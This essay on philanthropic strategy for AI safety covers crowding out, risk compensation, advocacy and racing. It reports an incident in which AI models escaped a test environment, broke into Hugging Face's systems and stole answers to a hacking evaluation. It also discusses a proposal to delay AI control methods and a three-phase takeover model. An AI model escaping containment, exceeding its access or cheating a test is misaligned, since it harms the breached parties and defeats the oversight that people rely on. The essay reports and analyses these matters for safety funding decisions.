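Influencing a larger budget can look much better than making grants directly. If a $1 million campaign has a 5% chance of redirecting $200 million to safety, it redirects $10 million on average. That is ten times what it cost, but only if the 5% is right and the redirected money is as useful as the funder's own grants would be. A government might spend it slowly, or take it from something that was already helping. The table, which is also invented, shows what happens if either assumption is wrong:

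| Chance of success | Gain per redirected dollar, compared with a direct grant | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | $10 million |
| 5% | 0.2 | $2 million |
| 0.5% | 1 | $1 million |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | $0.2 million |

Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance by thinking about it, and finding out from a track record takes a long time. If every campaign had a 5% chance of success, a funder who paid for 50 of them would still have an 8% chance of seeing none succeed. The funder would find out sooner by looking at similar campaigns run by other people.

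Several groups may also claim the same success. If five organisations lobbied for the $200 million and each reports having redirected it, their donors will believe they have moved $1 billion in total. The funder should ask how much lower the chance of success would have been without each group. Timing also matters because influence fades as officials and managers change jobs.

### Two equilibria

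In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

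After the incident, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that funders should think of safety effort as having an equilibrium, a level it tends to return to when somebody pushes it up or down. The first of the argument's two mechanisms is commercial. Safety research protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company pays for it until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. In the simplest version, if the company wants $100 million of such research and a charity publishes $10 million of it for free, the company buys only the other $90 million, and the total stays the same.

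The second mechanism works like a thermostat. Visible incidents worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. This prevents incidents, so people worry less and the effort falls again. Even a funder who avoided the first mechanism by paying for safety work that no company would have done might therefore achieve little in the long run, because with fewer incidents, everyone else would do less. Effort may also settle at far too low a level, since people judge by the dangers they can see.

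The writer therefore advises funders to avoid work that an AI company might produce by itself within a few months. The writer instead recommends funding ambitious alignment research that companies have little reason to support, ways of verifying a treaty, and political advocacy. If a serious incident occurs, groups that have already explained the danger and drafted a response may suddenly have a lot of influence. The writer thinks the world might have been better prepared for COVID-19 if well-funded groups had already been lobbying for pandemic preparedness.

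A more troubling suggestion is that companies should delay using *AI control*, methods for keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to, so that small disasters can still serve as warnings. The writer imagines three phases. In the first, AIs couldn't take over the world even if nobody restrained them. In the second, only control methods stop them. In the third, nothing can stop them, so they have to be aligned. Ideally, companies would develop control methods during the first phase but not use them until the second.

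### How complete are the responses?

Nobody seems to have measured how much companies cut their own safety spending when outsiders give more. One possible starting point is *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which used a language model to sort companies' publications by title and tracked the share about safety over time. Someone could check whether that share falls in areas that philanthropists start to fund, although publications are a poor measure of spending. Companies may also have little safety spending to cut. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A company can also respond to outside funding by not hiring people it otherwise would have hired, which would be even harder to detect.

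AI companies in the same business differ in how much effort they put into safety, which suggests that commercial value alone doesn't determine that effort. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic earned the highest grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Part of the difference may be commercial, because a company that sells to banks has more to gain from a reputation for safety than one that gives its models away. But the beliefs of leaders and staff probably matter too, and outsiders can sometimes change those beliefs.

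A company might also respond by taking more risks. The economist Philip Trammell studies this in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). The standard example is a 1975 study by Peltzman, which found that when cars became safer, drivers largely cancelled the benefit by driving more dangerously. In Trammell's model, outsiders add to a lab's safety work and the lab then decides how capable a system to build. One simple version has:

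chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

Here C is the system's capability and S is the total safety work. If people survive, the lab gets a benefit of C plus 1, where the 1 stands for the value of life without AI. If they don't, it gets nothing. The lab does best by choosing C = S − 1 whenever S is above 1, which gives these results:

| Safety work, S | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability stayed at 1 |
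|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%, because the lab uses the extra safety to build something much more powerful. The lab is better off by its own standards, as its expected benefit rises from 1.2 to 1.9. If the lab had not changed its plans, the same work would have raised the chance of survival to 78%.

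Which column is closer to the truth depends on whether safety concerns are what limits the lab. In 2024, Trammell thought they were hardly limiting any lab, so outside safety work was unlikely to make labs take much more risk. He expected this to change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks, and it may be changing now. In November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models so that safeguards could catch up, which made better safeguards a way to release those models sooner.

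#### Does the thermostat work?

Some evidence supports the first half of the thermostat, in which incidents lead to more safety effort. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened the controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and promised stronger monitoring of internal tests. It also brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Others in the industry wanted OpenAI to disclose more, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*.

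The claim that effort falls once incidents stop is mostly conjecture so far. Some effort would probably last, because laws passed in a panic usually stay in force afterwards, and people who have moved into safety research don't all leave when the news improves. Some effort also has little to do with incidents. Coefficient Giving, for example, says it is spending more mainly because it expects powerful AI sooner, and wants organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors.

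#### Is it worth letting small disasters happen?

Suppose a control method would prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Suppose also that the incident, if it happened, would have a 10% chance of leading to a law that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Preventing it then gives up an expected risk reduction of 0.2 percentage points. Prevention is still better if more than one such incident in 500 would itself become the catastrophe, even before counting the people whom ordinary incidents hurt. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small risk of catastrophe can outweigh the value of a possible warning.

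The reply is that in the first phase the chance of an incident getting out of hand is practically zero. But relying on this requires knowing which phase we are in, and the writer admits that the second could start soon. The argument for allowing incidents could also apply to nearly all alignment work, since almost any of it might prevent something that would have alarmed people. The argument only makes sense for someone who is fairly sure that the remaining problems would otherwise be fatal.

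People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident. A government that hears about a break-in may regulate hacking and ignore the possibility of losing control of AI, unless somebody has already explained the connection. People can also learn from near misses that hurt no one, if companies disclose them and let outsiders investigate. The case for funding advocacy and treaty verification therefore seems much stronger than the case for leaving safeguards switched off.

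### Which routes of influence work?

#### Joining a company

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains a decision to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. The main reason for taking the job is that the values a company sets out for its models could reduce the risk from AI considerably, and only a few people get to write them. Carlsmith takes two objections seriously. Anthropic might do more harm than good by intensifying the race and bringing dangerous systems closer. People who want an enforceable global limit on AI development may also think that working for a developer undermines that goal. Carlsmith supports such limits too, but still thinks this job may be the best available way to help.

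Both objections are about how others react. If Carlsmith had declined the job, Anthropic would have hired someone else, so Carlsmith's contribution is the difference between what the two would do. That difference could be large if the replacement would care mainly about pleasing customers. Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, hopes for a wider effect, with one company developing cheap safety measures that its rivals copy and trying out policies that governments can later require. The record of Anthropic's voluntary commitments partly supports this. Other companies and lawmakers borrowed from them, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An insider's influence is also hard for outsiders to verify, because the most important decisions are often confidential.

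#### Producing methods for others

A researcher who publishes a safety method can influence every company at once. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that this could backfire. Without regulation, cautious companies adopt the method and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead. Their lead then grows because more capable AI helps them make further progress.

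This is a serious problem only if the method is expensive to use. A cheap method wouldn't slow anybody down much, and one that makes products more reliable might help the cautious company compete. But companies are also most likely to develop cheap, profitable methods without help, so a funder who picks research that companies will happily adopt may be funding work they would have done anyway. Research that companies would never have done themselves may sit unused until a law requires it. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that highly theoretical work probably adds more to the total than empirical work, because fewer people would otherwise do it.

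A funder can avoid this problem by paying for both costly methods and campaigns to make them compulsory. It can also make a costly method cheaper, as long as the companies weren't about to do so themselves.

#### Advising governments and campaigning in public

The evidence that officials respond to good explanations is encouraging but mostly anecdotal. One policy advocate in Germany finds that politicians are often shocked to hear the details of the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that they had learned little from the headline alone. ControlAI's 112 supporters among British lawmakers are better evidence, though their support hasn't yet led to a law. Money for persuading officials may stay scarce even if giving grows, because Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the equity in its new fund for lobbying or political donations.

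Public campaigns can reach more people, but not always with the intended message. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against a future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", whereas anger at powerful and unaccountable AI executives is widespread. Joining forces with angry people would make the movement bigger, but it would also bring in supporters who care about other things and might be satisfied by a tax or an executive's resignation. A few of them cheer attacks on executives, which could discredit everyone else. The organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund have already said that they don't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work likely to coarsen public debate about AI.

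### When others push back

Political success invites opposition. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reported in July that industry-backed super PACs were trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them. The main example was Alex Bores, who wrote an AI bill in New York's state legislature. Of the $50.7 million spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Bores's campaign for Congress, and Bores lost the June primary. In an interview quoted by Bot Mutiny, Bores argued that the spending had at least made AI a more prominent issue. That may be true, but other legislators could reasonably conclude that writing an AI bill could end their careers.

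The industry's political spending drew opposition of its own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. By late October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans these groups backed then lost, as did their biggest bet, in South Carolina. These defeats don't prove that the money was useless, because voters may have rejected those candidates for other reasons, and only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to close general election races.

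Whether opponents can cancel out a campaign depends partly on how much each side already spends. Suppose the chance that a bill passes equals its supporters' share of total spending on it. If supporters spend $20 million and opponents $60 million, the chance is 25%. If supporters then double their spending and opponents do nothing, it rises to 40%. If opponents match the extra $20 million, it still rises to 33%. To bring it back to 25%, opponents would have to spend another $60 million, or three dollars for each extra dollar supporters spend. In this example, extra advocacy is worthwhile even against a determined response, though companies with billions of dollars could probably find the $60 million.

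Countries can also react by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that one country's choice can change the other's. This can make racing the worse choice even in the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race have in mind. In that game, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing looks better whatever the rival does. But suppose the rival has a 10% chance of racing if the first country holds back and a 90% chance if it races. Holding back then scores 2.7 on average, and racing scores 2.2. With these numbers, which are again invented, racing is the worse choice if it would raise the rival's chance of racing above 65%.

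A campaigner who persuades a government that superintelligence would decide the next war may start the race that the campaign was meant to prevent. People who want to keep a careful company in front face a similar problem. The lead is useful only if the company can give up some of it to work on safety, and its rivals may put less effort into safety the closer they think they are to losing.
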